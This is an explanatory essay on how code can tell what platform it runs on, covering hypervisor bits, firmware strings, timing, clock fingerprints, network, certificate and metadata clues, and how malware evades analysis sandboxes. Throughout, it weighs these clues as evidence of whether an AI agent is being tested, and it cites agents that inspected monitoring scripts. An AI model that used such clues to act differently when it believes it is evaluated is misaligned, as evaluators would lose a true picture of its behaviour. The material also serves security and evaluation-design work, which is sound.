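Most of what code can learn from the processor, the kernel and the clocks is a property of the platform rather than a label, so an operator may have to change the platform to change it. This information mainly indicates what kind of machine the code is running on, and some of it identifies the company that owns the machine.

### The processor's answers

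Programs need to check which features a processor has before using them. On x86 processors, the type that Intel and AMD make, any program can do this with the CPUID instruction. It returns the processor's model, details of its caches (small, fast memories), and a long series of bits that each show whether the processor has a particular feature.

One of these is the *hypervisor bit*. According to VMware, which makes virtual machine software, Intel and AMD reserved this bit so that hypervisors could indicate their presence to the guest. Physical processors leave it at 0 and hypervisors set it to 1. A program that finds a 1 can request the *vendor string*, a short text identifying the hypervisor. The string is "VMwareVMware" for VMware, "Microsoft Hv" for Microsoft's hypervisor and "KVMKVMKVM" for KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux.

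The hypervisor intercepts CPUID and supplies the answer, so it can put its own name there or give a false answer. Costa warns in *KVM CPUID bits* that looking for KVM's string doesn't always work, because the software that sets up a guest can mask it before the guest starts. Most hypervisors don't hide their presence. For example, the source code of crosvm, a small hypervisor from Google's Chromium project, explicitly turns the bit on for its guests. A 1 is therefore almost conclusive evidence of a hypervisor, while a 0 is good but weaker evidence against one.

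Personal computers can run hypervisors too, so finding one doesn't show that the code is on a rented server. Microsoft's hypervisor can run underneath an ordinary Windows 11 desktop, and Docker on an Apple laptop runs its Linux containers inside a virtual machine. Recent Apple laptops and many cloud servers have ARM processors, which lack the CPUID instruction, so a check written only for x86 would find nothing on them, even if the machine was virtual. Microsoft's *Feature and Interface Discovery* gives a different method for detecting a hypervisor on ARM.

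The processor model a guest sees may be real, generic or a mixture. QEMU, a program that often supplies the imitation hardware for KVM, can pass the host's exact model to the guest, but its manual warns that this makes it unsafe to move a running guest to another host. Operators who want to move guests therefore show them a more generic processor. Firecracker, for example, has a template that makes a newer Intel processor look like an older one, so that a saved microVM can resume on either. An agent could mistake this compatibility measure for an attempt to deceive it. The code in Chromium's repository takes the guest's processor count from the guest's own settings, but appears to copy the brand name and cache details from the host.

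A hypervisor can't hide every property of the processor from a guest. According to *Feature Levelling*, a document about Xen, another hypervisor, a guest that ignores the list of features and tries them will find some that the list omits. The hypervisor also can't hide how the processor handles certain arithmetic errors.

Containers have no hypervisor of their own, so CPUID returns what it would return on the host. *Everywhere All at Once* (Zhao, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) studied gVisor on Cloud Run, a Google service that runs customers' containers. gVisor replaced the file in which Linux lists the processor's model and caches, but a program could still get the real details by using CPUID. The instruction involves no system call, so gVisor did not intercept it.

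### Why cloud machines carry their provider's name

A machine's firmware, the built-in software that starts it, provides a table with the manufacturer, product name and serial number. On a virtual machine, the hypervisor supplies these values. A listing published as *dmidecode* shows the table from a machine on EC2, Amazon Web Services' virtual machine rental service. The manufacturer is "Amazon EC2", and the product is "m5.large", the machine size the customer chose. Another line states that the system is a virtual machine.

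Other providers do the same. Google Cloud's *Detect if a VM is running in Compute Engine* tells customers to look for the product name "Google Compute Engine". The cloud company DigitalOcean puts its own name in the manufacturer field, according to a comment on Launchpad, Ubuntu's bug-tracking site.

Customers' software needs these names. Many cloud machines run a program called cloud-init when they first start, and it reads the product name to work out which cloud it is in, as another discussion on Launchpad explains. AWS expects customers who run the same application in its cloud and elsewhere to need this check. Microsoft's *Is this real?* adds that software may check for a virtual machine because a device driver may not work properly in one, or because a software company may want to charge differently for virtual processors. The operating system also benefits from detecting a virtual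 machine. Microsoft's hypervisor, for example, can recommend that a guest turn off alarms that depend on prompt signals from the hardware, because they might go off whenever the hypervisor is busy.

The names are less reliable in some places than others. The long identifier in an EC2 machine's firmware normally begins with "EC2", but AWS's *Detect whether a host is an EC2 instance* warns that other machines' identifiers may begin that way by chance. Each character is one of 16 possible digits, so about 1 in 4,096 random identifiers should begin with "EC2". A real EC2 machine's identifier can also begin with something else, because some firmware stores the characters in a different order. For stronger proof, AWS provides a signed document that software can verify.

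Code in a container can usually read the names in the host's firmware table, so on EC2 it can read Amazon's. MicroVMs often start their kernel directly, without conventional firmware, and may have no such table. Where the names exist, they are good evidence of who owns the hardware, but not of who is renting it.

The list of devices usually adds little. KVM guests tend to have a virtio disk and network card, which are designed for virtual machines. An agent that has already seen the hypervisor bit learns almost nothing from them, since both clues have the same cause.

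The processor count and memory size can help tell a container from a virtual machine. A virtual machine has the processors its operator assigned, while a container often shows all the host's processors even when the kernel allows it only a small share of their time. An agent that counts 64 processors but gets the speed of two is probably in a container on a large shared server.

### The kernel's version number

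A kernel's version often contains a label as well as a number. Ubuntu's kernels for Amazon's cloud, for example, have names ending in "aws".

gVisor is not Linux, so its developers had to choose a version number for it to give. thundergolfer (2024), in *Update kernel version reported by uname -r*, a request on gVisor's GitHub page, pointed out that the number was 4.4.0 and hadn't changed in more than five years. Linux 4.4 dates from January 2016. An agent that found this kernel under a 2024 edition of Ubuntu could conclude that the machine was badly out of date. A better explanation is gVisor, because few people would combine the two on a real machine. That still wouldn't suggest a test, since gVisor was Cloud Run's default for customers' services when Zhao and colleagues studied it.

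Linux also provides a line of text that shows who built the kernel, on which machine and when. Developers can replace all three details. The project described in */proc/version* uses a dummy user and a build date of 1 January 1970, partly to avoid leaking information about the host and partly to make repeated builds more alike.

When layers are nested, a tool's result depends on which layer it examines. systemd's detection tool identifies only the innermost one, so in a Docker container on a Claude Code cloud machine it would report Docker but not the virtual machine, although an option restricts the search to virtual machines.

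The table summarises what code can normally read under each kind of isolation. The gVisor column lists what Zhao and colleagues found on Cloud Run, except for the kernel version, which comes from thundergolfer's request.

| Clue | Container | MicroVM | gVisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor model | Host's | Host's or a generic one, as the operator chooses | Imitation in files; host's through CPUID |
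| Hypervisor bit | 1 only if the host is itself virtual | Normally 1 | 1 only if the host is itself virtual |
| Firmware names | Usually the host's | Often none | Only what gVisor's imitation files include |
| Kernel version | Host's | Guest's | 4.4.0 in late 2024 |
| Time since start | Host's | Guest's | gVisor's own figure |

### How a delay reveals a hypervisor

A guest may be able to detect a hypervisor even if someone has masked the hypervisor bit and vendor string, because intercepting an instruction takes time. The University of Calgary project page *Virtual Machine Fingerprinting* lists CPUID's execution time among the possible signs of a virtual machine.

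On a physical machine, the processor executes the CPUID instruction directly. In a virtual machine that intercepts CPUID, the processor saves the guest's state and switches to the hypervisor, which prepares the result. The processor then restores the guest's state and resumes the guest. Ordinary arithmetic needs none of these steps, so it runs at about the same speed on physical and virtual machines.

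A program can measure the delay with the *timestamp counter*, a number in the processor that starts at zero when the machine starts. On modern processors it rises at a fixed rate, typically a few billion counts per second, even when the processor slows down to save power. The program reads the counter, runs CPUID, reads the counter again and subtracts the first reading from the second.

A single measurement is unreliable because the kernel may pause the program to handle a network packet or run another program while the counter keeps rising. Cloud machines are especially noisy because they also run other customers' programs. *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks Are Feasible in the Modern Public Cloud*, by Zhao, Morrison and colleagues (2024), notes that researchers had mostly demonstrated such measurements on their own quiet machines.

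Suppose, using invented figures, that CPUID takes 150 counts on a physical machine and 1,500 in a virtual one. A program on the physical machine measures it nine times. Eight measurements give 150, but the kernel interrupts the other, which gives 30,000. The average is about 3,470, more than twice the figure for a virtual machine, while the median is still 150. If the program had measured only once, it could have got 30,000, with no other measurements to compare it with.

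Repetition also reduces smaller random errors. If the errors are independent, the average of 100 measurements varies only a tenth as much as a single one. Repetition doesn't help if something disturbs every measurement. When Zhao and colleagues measured the counter's rate on Cloud Run, ten repetitions gave a consistent result on most hosts, with a standard deviation below 100 counts per second. But on 58 of 586 hosts, results varied by at least 10,000 counts per second even after 100 repetitions with a longer wait. Mostly the same hosts gave inconsistent results each time, so the cause was probably something about those machines.

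The hypervisor can also falsify the measurement by intercepting each reading of the counter and subtracting the time the hypervisor itself has used. This slows every program that checks the time. Zhao and colleagues cite a report that the Cassandra database's write latency on Amazon's machines fell 43% after it stopped using a clock that required a switch to the kernel.

A slow CPUID adds evidence only when the hypervisor bit is 0, because the mismatch suggests that someone masked the bit. Malware authors use timing checks for this reason. An operator who masks the bit but leaves the delay makes the machine more distinctive, since nearly every cloud machine has the bit set and very few show the mismatch.

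Timing CPUID doesn't reveal a container, because a container doesn't intercept the instruction. gVisor adds its delay to system calls instead. An agent has to run a program to measure these delays, because the model takes seconds to generate text, and the interval between two tool calls can't reveal a delay of less than a microsecond.

### Recognising one physical machine by its clock

The timestamp counter can also identify an individual host. Zhao and colleagues studied whether an attacker could get onto the same physical machine as a chosen victim and tell when this had happened. An attacker on the same machine can try to steal secrets by watching how the victim's program uses the processor's caches.

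They studied *function-as-a-service*, in which customers upload small programs and the provider decides when and where to run them. The provider doesn't reveal which host runs a program. On Cloud Run, gVisor also hid the host's network address and the time since it last started, but it didn't hide the processor's counter. The researchers used this to calculate when the host had started:

start time = current time − (counter ÷ counts per second)

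For example, if a processor's counter increases 2 billion times per second and has reached 1,728 trillion, the host started 864,000 seconds ago, or ten days. Providers restart their hosts at different moments, for maintenance or after a fault, so few hosts share a start time to the second. The researchers rounded the start time to the nearest second and combined it with the processor model to make a fingerprint.

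To test this, the researchers launched 800 containers at once in each of three American data centers and repeated the experiment five times. Containers on one host share its random number generator, so to check independently which containers shared a host, the researchers had groups of them use it heavily at the same moment and looked for those that slowed each other down. Testing in groups, guided by the fingerprints, took a minute or two and cost at most $3, whereas testing all 319,600 pairs separately would have taken almost nine hours and cost about $645.

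The fingerprints were perfect in 14 of the 15 experiments and nearly perfect in the other. Their average accuracy was 0.9999 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both false matches and missed ones. The researchers found at least 1,702 hosts in the largest data center. Singling out one of them takes about 10.7 bits of identifying information, which the start time easily provides.

However, the fingerprints expire, because a processor's true rate differs slightly from its advertised one and this makes the calculated start time drift. With an error of one part in a million, the start time moves by 0.086 seconds a day and crosses into a different second within about twelve days. On Cloud Run, a tenth of the fingerprints had expired after about two days.

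Virtual machines gave much better protection. Cloud Run also offers small virtual machines, whose hypervisor adjusts the counter so that it appears to start at zero when the guest does. The counter still rises at the host's own rate, which varies slightly between hosts, and the researchers used the guest kernel's figure for that rate as a fingerprint. Containers on the same host always matched, but only 48% of matching pairs actually shared a host. Linux rounds the rate to the nearest thousand counts per second, so on average about two hosts had the same figure.

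The researchers reported their findings to Google in August 2023, and Google classified them as an abuse risk and assigned them to its Trust & Safety team. Virtual machines can be fixed, because modern processors can disguise the counter's value and rate without slowing programs down. For gVisor as Cloud Run used it, the host's kernel would have to intercept every reading of the counter, which would slow programs down as described above. In *From Colocation to Exfiltration* (2025), Zhao, Morrison and colleagues wrote that cloud companies still doubted whether such attacks were practical, and demonstrated a leak between customers on Cloud Run.

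Microsoft's Azure Functions is affected as well as Google's service. *Bit of a Close Talker* (2025) describes five attempts there to get an attacking account onto the same host as a victim's program. The researchers owned both accounts. All five attempts succeeded, and together they cost less than $25.

An agent that kept a record of such a fingerprint could tell if a later session ran on the same machine. It couldn't tell from the fingerprint whether the same customer was behind both sessions, since many customers share a cloud host. The risk is greater for an organisation that runs all its tests on a few servers of its own, because those servers' fingerprints would recur in its tests and appear nowhere else. Anyone with a list of them could recognise a test immediately.

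### Uptime and the date

*Uptime* is the time since a system last started. A short uptime is normal in services that give every job a new virtual machine, as Claude Code's cloud service does, so it doesn't necessarily mean that someone has just set up the machine for a test. An uptime of 200 days suggests a permanent server or a container on one, which could still belong to a laboratory. Under gVisor, the uptime may be a few minutes even though the processor's counter shows that the host has been running for weeks, because the uptime covers only the sandbox.

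Uptime and clock time can mislead when a virtual machine resumes from a saved state, because its uptime can continue from the old value and its clock may be wrong until something corrects it. AWS gives each EC2 machine an identifier that changes when someone copies the machine. Software that remembers the old identifier can detect that it is running in a copy, but it can't determine from the identifier why someone made the copy.

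A stopped clock is more unusual. If the time is identical before and after a ten-second wait, someone has almost certainly interfered with the clock, since working clocks don't stop by themselves. Testers might do this because a fixed date makes runs easier to repeat and compare. Programmers also do it, for instance to check how billing software behaves at the end of February, so an agent fixing such software for a customer may find a frozen clock too. Often only the date that programs request is fixed, while the processor's counter keeps rising.

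The calendar date is harder for a model to judge. People use a model for months or years after its training data end, so the real date can look like the distant future. At least one model has treated such a date as made up, mistaking the limit of its own knowledge for evidence about the machine.

A late date is hardly evidence of a test, because nearly all deployments and nearly all tests of the finished model happen after the training data end. If anything, a date long after the end of training slightly favors deployment, because developers do much of their testing before release. An early date is far more informative. A model can't be running before the latest event in its training data, so if the data include an event from June and the clock shows March of the same year, the clock is wrong. The cause could be a deliberate setting, a restored copy or a fault.

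A model may also place its training cutoff too early, because people go on writing about events for years and the last months before the cutoff are thinly covered in the training data. Other dates on the machine can help an agent estimate when it is running, if the agent interprets them correctly. The run can't be earlier than the release date of the newest installed package. The firmware of the EC2 machine in the published listing dates from October 2017, and a kernel's build date may be 1970, but neither indicates when the agent is running.

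## What the network shows

An agent can read all the clues described so far on its own machine. Network connections add information about other machines, including which ones the sandbox can reach, who runs them, and who allowed the connection. An agent learns much of this during ordinary work, for instance when it tries to download a package.

### Answers, refusals and silence

To open a web page, a program looks up the site's address through DNS, then connects to it. Either step can fail, and different failures have different causes.

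| Result | Common causes |
|---|---|
| Immediate error that the network is unreachable | The machine has no network adapter, or no route to that address |
| No address for the name | The name doesn't exist, or the DNS server handles only internal names |
| Quick refusal | The other machine is on but no program there accepts the connection, or a firewall rejects it openly |
| Silence until the program gives up | A firewall discards the request, or no machine has that address |
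| Error message from a proxy | The operator's rules forbid the destination |

One failed connection proves little, but a pattern across several destinations can be informative. If package registries respond but no other public site does, somebody has probably configured the network to allow only listed destinations.

DNS can also reveal a network that the agent can't use. Many companies run DNS servers that give out addresses for internal names outsiders can't look up. An agent that gets an address for such a name has good evidence that it is connected to that company's network, even if a firewall blocks the connection. If a lookup fails but a download works, that suggests a proxy, because a proxy can look up names for the sandbox.

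Docker's *Network policies* describes a proxy of this kind for agents' sandboxes. The proxy runs on the customer's computer and carries only web traffic, while Docker blocks every other kind of connection. An agent in the sandbox can open a public web page but can't connect directly to a database on the internet.

Some refusals are temporary. In one NVIDIA sandbox, a blocked request waits in a list until the user approves or rejects it, and an approved address stays open until the user destroys the sandbox. If an address refuses a connection and then accepts one a minute later, a person may well be watching, but that person could be a customer or a tester.

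### What a list of permitted destinations reveals

A sandbox that blocks most connections may still allow access to package registries, code hosts and internal development services, as InfoQ (2026) notes. Someone has to choose these exceptions, and the choices reflect what their organisation uses.

GitLab hosts code and runs agents on it, and its *Remote execution environment sandbox* lists four destinations that are always open. Two are names for the local machine and its host, the third is GitLab's own agent service, and the fourth is the GitLab server that holds the customer's code. For customers of the public site, that server is gitlab.com, which identifies only GitLab, but a company that runs its own GitLab server usually gives it an address containing the company's name.

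Customers can also turn on a recommended list of more than 100 domains, mostly code hosts and package registries. GitLab wrote this list for everyone, so it reveals nothing about a particular customer. The same is true of the ready-made "Open" and "Balanced" policies in Docker's newer documentation.

Entries that customers add are more revealing. Treasure AI, which sells software for running agents, tells administrators to start with the outside hosts that their organisation's tools and connections need, so the result resembles a list of suppliers. An agent that could reach one hospital's booking system and a particular payroll company would have good evidence of who operated it, even on a machine with a generic hostname and username.

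An agent can sometimes learn what is on the list without trying addresses. GitLab customers can put a project's extra destinations in a settings file in the repository, where an agent working on the project can read them. Treasure AI enforces its rules outside the sandbox and hides them from ordinary users, so an agent there could learn them only by making requests. Some sandboxes log such requests. Docker's log, for example, shows the operator each host the sandbox tried to reach, the rule that applied and the number of requests.

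### Addresses, regions and package mirrors

A machine's own network address usually reveals little. Addresses beginning with 10, 172.16 to 172.31, or 192.168 are for private networks, and any organisation can reuse them, so thousands of unrelated networks may contain a machine at 10.0.0.5. Home routers often assign addresses that begin with 192.168, but many offices use these too.

The *outgoing address*, the one websites receive, is more informative. Public registers list who holds each block of addresses, and commercial databases estimate where the block is used. For a cloud sandbox, the holder is typically the cloud company, and the location is a data center or proxy that may be on a different continent from the customer. Because Docker's proxy runs on the customer's computer, websites normally receive the address of the customer's home or office connection instead. A university or laboratory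 with its own block of addresses could then be identified by name.

Many organisations also keep a *package mirror*, their own copy of a public package registry, to check software before employees install it. Package tools store the mirror's address in their settings, and the address often includes the organisation's domain. A mirror with no packages newer than a certain date might belong to testers who want repeatable runs. But companies also hold back new releases in case they contain malware, so a gap of a few weeks is weak evidence of testing.

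### Certificates and interception

Web connections normally use an encryption system called TLS. At the start of a connection, the server presents a *certificate*, a file that contains the domain names it covers, an encryption key, its start and expiry dates, and the name of its issuer. The issuer is a *certificate authority*, an organisation that checks that the applicant controls the domain and signs the certificate. Every machine has a list of authorities whose signatures it accepts.

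Companies often run a private certificate authority for their internal servers and name it after themselves. A certificate can also cover several domains, so connecting to one server may reveal the names of others. In AISI's experiment with a sandboxed agent, certificates were one of the places where the agent found the institute's name.

Certificates also make some proxies visible. Encryption normally prevents a proxy from reading the traffic it carries, but an *intercepting proxy* gets around this by splitting the connection in two. When code in a Docker sandbox requests a page from GitHub, the proxy accepts the connection itself and presents a certificate for GitHub's domain signed by Docker's certificate authority. The code accepts the certificate because the sandbox's list of trusted authorities includes Docker's. The proxy then decrypts the request, applies the operator's rules, re-encrypts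 it and sends it to the real GitHub. For certain services, the proxy also adds login details that the code in the sandbox never receives.

The certificate's issuer reveals the interception. GitHub's real certificate is issued by a public certificate authority, while the substitute is issued by the proxy's own. If dozens of unrelated websites have certificates from the same unfamiliar issuer, a proxy is almost certainly intercepting the traffic. The issuer's name may identify the operator, or only the company that made the proxy.

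Some programs accept only one certificate for a site, so they fail behind an intercepting proxy that presents its own. Docker lets operators exempt such sites from interception, so an agent may see genuine certificates for some sites and the proxy's certificates for the rest. This mixture is a sign of ordinary maintenance rather than a badly built deception.

Filtering proxies can cause other unusual failures. GitLab's *Duo Agent Platform workflows fail to start* (2026) describes how a change to the default settings in June 2026 stopped agents from starting in some customers' projects. The sandbox's outgoing proxy couldn't handle WebSockets (long-lasting two-way connections). Ordinary web requests can work in such an environment while one type of connection always fails, even though the customer and the work are real.

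### The cloud metadata service

Software on a rented cloud machine often needs information from the cloud company, such as the machine's ID, and credentials for the company's other services. A *metadata service* provides both at an address the machine can reach without using the internet. On AWS, the address is 169.254.169.254. According to AWS's *Get the full benefits of IMDSv2 and disable IMDSv1*, the service gives software temporary credentials that change frequently, so customers don't have to store permanent ones on each machine.

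This service also provides the signed document that proves a machine belongs to AWS, according to AWS's *Instance identity documents for Amazon EC2 instances*. The document includes the customer's account number, the machine's ID and type, the image it started from, and the data center zone. A sample that AWS published also includes the machine's private address and its launch time to the second.

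The account number belongs to one customer but contains no name, so an agent would know whose it was only if it had seen the number linked to an organisation, perhaps in a configuration file. *Tags*, labels that customers attach to their machines, can be much easier to interpret. A tag giving a project's name could directly reveal the purpose of a run, but the service returns tags only if the customer enables this.

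The original version of the service answers any simple request from the machine. Version 2 requires a program to request a secret token first and include it in later requests. According to AWS, a token lasts at most six hours and works only from the machine where the session began. The token requirement mainly protects against attackers who trick a web application into fetching an address for them. An agent with a shell can make both requests, so version 2 doesn't hide anything from it.

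The *hop limit*, the number of network steps that the reply containing the token may take, can keep the token from reaching containers. AWS lets customers set it from 1 to 64, according to *Configure the Instance Metadata Service options*. A container is often one step further from the service than the virtual machine that hosts it, so with a limit of 1, the virtual machine receives the token but the container may not.

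AWS's *IMDSv2* gives a default hop limit of 2 for machines running the current version of Amazon Linux, so that containers can use the instance metadata service. A customer's account-wide setting overrides that default, and a setting chosen at launch overrides both. Two containers built from the same image can therefore get different results if an administrator has changed the limit for one of them.

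Customers can also turn the service off, though software that relies on it will then fail. Docker's default rules block the whole range that contains the address. Blocking the service doesn't remove copies of its data that other programs have already made. The start-up program cloud-init saves the provider's metadata on the machine, as its *Instance Metadata* explains. The example there includes the cloud's name, the region and the machine's ID. An agent running directly on the virtual machine could read the saved copy, but one in a container normally couldn't.

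### Services that list their contents

A permitted service can identify its owner even if its address doesn't. A code server may list an organisation's projects and staff, and a private package registry may list software the organisation wrote for itself. A commercial model service usually offers its customers much the same catalogue, but a private one may list models the organisation trained, with names that describe their purpose. In AISI's experiment, one request returned over a thousand such names.

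Hiding the server behind a proxy with a neutral name doesn't change the list. To change it, the operator would have to restrict what the agent's login can see. Many services allow this, but someone has to set it up.

### Two closed test networks

In *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, the agent's container had no route to the internet and could reach only two servers. One ran the language model, and the other, the execution server, tested the inputs that the agent submitted.

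The harness ran inside the container and had to contact the model, so the model server isn't a sign of a test. Docker's default rules explicitly allow Anthropic's addresses for a similar reason. The execution server is more distinctive, because a coding agent normally delivers its work to a code server, and this agent could only submit inputs for scoring. Finding that server still added little evidence, since the task already required the agent to submit inputs.

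A real customer might also build this network. The researchers argue that local models suit this work because a laboratory would be very reluctant to send an unpatched program's code to an outside company. A security team that reasoned the same way would also have a local model, a machine for testing inputs, and perhaps no internet connection.

In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran each trial in a virtual machine with no network adapter. They were studying whether agents would run a planted file that Python loads in place of one of its standard modules. Some agents tried to install a Python library for reading data, which would have shown them that they had no connection even if they weren't checking for one. A missing adapter is rarer than a blocked connection, because a cloud platform usually needs an adapter to deliver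 files or connect the sandbox to its proxy.

The researchers caution that agents may have inferred from the environment that they were in an evaluation and changed their behavior. They ran no trials with a network adapter, so they couldn't measure the adapter's effect. Agents also had stronger clues. In the paper's example of an agent voicing evaluation awareness, the agent calls the planted file a trap and doesn't mention the network. Agents also inspected their environment, for example by reading the scripts of a file-monitoring program to find out how the task would be checked.

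### Closed networks in ordinary companies

Companies restrict networks for reasons unrelated to testing AI. Many intercept employees' web traffic to look for malware and leaked documents, so an unfamiliar certificate issuer is normal on an office computer. For production use, Docker recommends blocking everything except listed destinations. GitLab offers an image whose agents need no outside internet connection while they work, for customers with strict compliance requirements such as those of the American government's cloud security program. It also sells government agencies a version for networks with no external connection.

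Network access can vary even within one real task. Wang and Zheng recommend splitting an agent's work into stages so that only a stage without network access reads untrusted material. A network can also be open by accident. GitLab warns that if its sandbox fails to start, the agent by default runs without it and can reach whatever the underlying machine can. The same customer's agent might therefore have a closed network on one machine and an open one on another.

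A closed network would be surprising on a hobbyist's laptop, so finding one there suggests a test. It is weaker evidence at a bank or a defense ministry, where closed networks may be as common in real work as in tests. An open network doesn't rule out a test. AISI says many of its evaluations need outside services, for example to see how agents respond to hostile content on the web. Testers can also supply imitation websites.

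## How malware detects virtual machines and analysis sandboxes

Malware authors usually have a financial reason to look for clues like these. *A fistful of red-pills* (Paleari, Martignoni and colleagues, 2009) explains that a malicious program that takes longer to analyze survives longer, infects more computers and earns more.

Analysts first studied suspicious programs by reading their code. Malware authors made this harder by compressing or scrambling the code, so analysts began to run the programs and watch what they did, as Afianian, Niksefat and colleagues recount in *Malware Dynamic Analysis Evasion Techniques* (2018). An analyst can do this by hand with a *debugger*, which runs another program one step at a time. Security companies receive too many new files for that, so they mostly rely on automated analysis sandboxes. They often use the sandbox's record to decide whether a file is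 malicious, so a program that does nothing harmful during the recording may pass as harmless.

Security researchers say a program has a *split personality* when it behaves differently in different environments. Malware of this kind typically looks for signs of analysis and, if it finds any, exits or behaves like an ordinary program.

If malware mistakes a victim's computer for an analysis sandbox, its author loses one victim, but if it mistakes a sandbox for a victim's computer, security companies may learn to block it everywhere. The author can therefore benefit if the malware treats a computer as a sandbox on evidence that wouldn't convince a neutral observer.

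### The main checks and the defenses

The table lists the main kinds of check. The *registry* is the database in which Windows keeps its settings.

| What the malware looks for | Why an analysis sandbox has it | Defense | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of virtual machine software in drivers, the registry or network adapter addresses | Most analysis sandboxes are virtual machines | Remove or change the names | One forgotten name is enough |
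| Instructions that give wrong results | Some sandboxes imitate the processor in software | Fix the imitation or use a real processor | Real machines are harder to monitor and to run in large numbers |
| Operations that take an unusual time | Hypervisors and monitoring tools add delays | Falsify the clock | Every clock has to agree |
| One processor, little memory, a small disk | Operators fit many sandboxes on one server | Provide more, or report false figures | More hardware costs money |
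| A debugger or monitoring program | Analysts need it to see what the malware does | Hide it or give false answers | Each new check needs another fix |
| No documents, browsing history or mouse movement | Nobody uses the machine | Invent a history and simulate a user | The invention must be consistent and current |

Malware analysts face considerable pressure to economise on hardware. Maffia, Nisi and colleagues ran 150 virtual machines on one server for *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques* (2021), giving each a single processor and 2 GB of memory. In *Shedding Light on the Targeted Victim Profiles of Malicious Downloaders* (2022), Labrèche, Mariconti and Stringhini tested their disguised virtual machines with a popular detection tool. The machines passed 50 of the tool's 54 tests, and limited hardware caused some of the failures.

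Some malware waits before acting instead of checking for a sandbox, since a sandbox can spend only a few minutes on each file. Maffia and colleagues countered this by shortening the wait and adding the skipped time to every clock reading the program received. Malware can respond by checking whether time is passing too quickly.

Sui and colleagues divide these checks into generations. Malware first looked for the names of virtual machine software, then for flaws in timing and processor emulation, and then for signs that a person used the computer.

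### The Red Pill

In November 2004, the security researcher Joanna Rutkowska published a test that could detect a hypervisor with a single processor instruction. She called it the Red Pill, after the pill in *The Matrix* that shows the hero his world is a simulation. Her announcement survives in a mailing-list post, *VMWare Detection?*, by Polazzo (2004). Rutkowska wrote that the trick would detect any hypervisor on a Pentium processor, and that she wasn't the first to discover it.

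When a key press or network packet needs attention, the processor finds the code to handle it in a table in memory. It stores the table's address in a *register*, a small storage slot inside the processor. The host and the guest each need such a table, but a processor has only one register for the address, so a hypervisor has to keep the tables at different addresses. Processors of the time let any program read the register without the hypervisor intervening, so a program in a guest could find an address where its own operating system would never have put the table. The University of Calgary page compares this to waking up and finding that your home address is two blocks away.

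The test was less general than the announcement claimed. Quist and Smith considered it effective on single-processor machines but described problems with it. On a machine with multiple processors, each processor has its own table, so the address depends on which one runs the test. In *When the Red Pill is Hard to Swallow*, Geffner describes real malware that used a version of the test. He expected the malware to detect the virtual machine he was studying it in, but the address there was the same as on his physical computer.

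The test also had a defensive use. Rutkowska (2006) was amused that people had considered it malicious when it could now detect advanced *rootkits*, programs that hide an intruder's presence. These rootkits installed a hypervisor underneath the victim's operating system. Researchers now use *red pill* to mean any test of whether a program is running in a real or a virtual environment.

### Compatible but still detectable

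By 2007, some researchers hoped to build a *transparent* hypervisor, which a program in the guest couldn't distinguish from real hardware. Garfinkel, Adams and colleagues, a group that included VMware staff, argued in *Compatibility is Not Transparency* that this was infeasible. A virtual machine is compatible if ordinary software runs correctly on it. Its devices have to work, but they don't have to be a combination found in any real computer. VMware's software always imitated the same old Intel motherboard chips, so a guest could find two AMD processors and 8 GB of memory on an Intel board from the 1990s. Imitating modern devices accurately would take continuous work and introduce new bugs that malware could detect.

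The guest also shares the processor's small internal memories with the hypervisor. Garfinkel and colleagues wrote a program that measured the capacity of one of them, then measured it again while repeatedly triggering the hypervisor. On a virtual machine, the second result was smaller because the hypervisor had taken some of the space.

Timing was the hardest difference to remove. A hypervisor can falsify the guest's clock, but a program can also compare the speeds of two operations or use messages from another computer as a clock. To make all these timings match real hardware, the hypervisor would have to simulate the whole computer one processor cycle at a time. Simulators that did this ran about 25,000 times slower than real hardware. Slower simulation makes the guest easier to detect from elsewhere on the network, because it falls further behind the clocks there.

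This argument applies to a determined opponent who can choose any test. Ordinary malware may not detect a given sandbox, because it contains only the tests its author included.

### Thousands of red pills in two hours

An *emulator* imitates the processor itself in software, which lets analysts observe every instruction. QEMU can work this way. Paleari and colleagues searched automatically for instructions that QEMU and Bochs, another emulator, handled incorrectly. They put a physical Pentium 4 and an emulator in the same starting state, ran the same instruction on both and compared the results. In one case, a bug made QEMU use the wrong memory address.

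Physical processors also differ from one another, so a difference alone didn't make a good test. Intel's specification leaves some results undefined, and newer processors have instructions that older ones lack. The researchers therefore ran every candidate test on six physical processors and several versions of each emulator, and kept only those that correctly distinguished emulators from physical processors every time.

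From 50,000 starting states, the researchers obtained 20,728 reliable red pills for QEMU and 2,973 for Bochs in about two hours. There were probably far fewer separate bugs, because the researchers tried each instruction with several inputs. The red pills involved 875 different instruction codes for QEMU and 171 for Bochs.

An emulator's developers can use such a list to fix the bugs, but malware can still detect the emulator if even one remains. Some analysts instead run malware on physical computers with no emulator or hypervisor. This avoids the bugs, but analysts can process fewer samples and have more trouble monitoring each one. Any monitoring software they install gives the malware something else to detect.

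### Signs that somebody uses the computer

Even a physical computer may look suspicious to malware if nobody has used it. Real computers accumulate browsing history, log entries, personal files and background programs with use, whereas analysis sandboxes are often reset to a clean saved state. In a 2017 study, Miramirkhani and colleagues called these traces *wear and tear* and, according to Sui and colleagues, could use them to distinguish real computers from sandboxes with 92.86% accuracy.

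That is about one mistake in 14. If the mistakes were equally common for both kinds of machine, a verdict of "sandbox" would have a likelihood ratio of 13. If, hypothetically, only one in 100 of a malware program's runs took place in a sandbox, that verdict would be right only about 12% of the time. The malware's author could still benefit, because the program would avoid 13 of every 14 sandboxes and lose only one victim in 14.

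Operators responded by making their machines look used. Maffia and colleagues filled their virtual machines with documents and spreadsheets. Labrèche and colleagues created browsing histories, mainly to imitate different kinds of user. Before starting the malware, they opened the ten most popular websites in a category such as sport or health. A browsing history that begins only a few minutes ago is itself unusual, which would weaken it as a disguise.

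### How common evasion is

Early estimates of how much malware evades analysis varied widely. Maffia and colleagues cite a 2008 study in which 40% of 6,900 samples behaved less maliciously under observation. Most of these reacted to a debugger, and only 4% of samples reacted to a virtual machine. A year later, another group found checks targeting its own sandbox in 0.03% of 901,294 samples. A 2012 study found checks for virtualization in 81.4% of 883 samples. These studies counted different things, so their results don't show whether evasion rose or fell.

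Maffia and colleagues ran 183,340 Windows programs, comprising malware from five years and 9,871 harmless programs, under a single monitoring tool. The tool recognised 53 known techniques for detecting an analysis environment or hindering later study of the program. It returned false results to checks that would have exposed it, so that malware would keep running and reveal any further checks.

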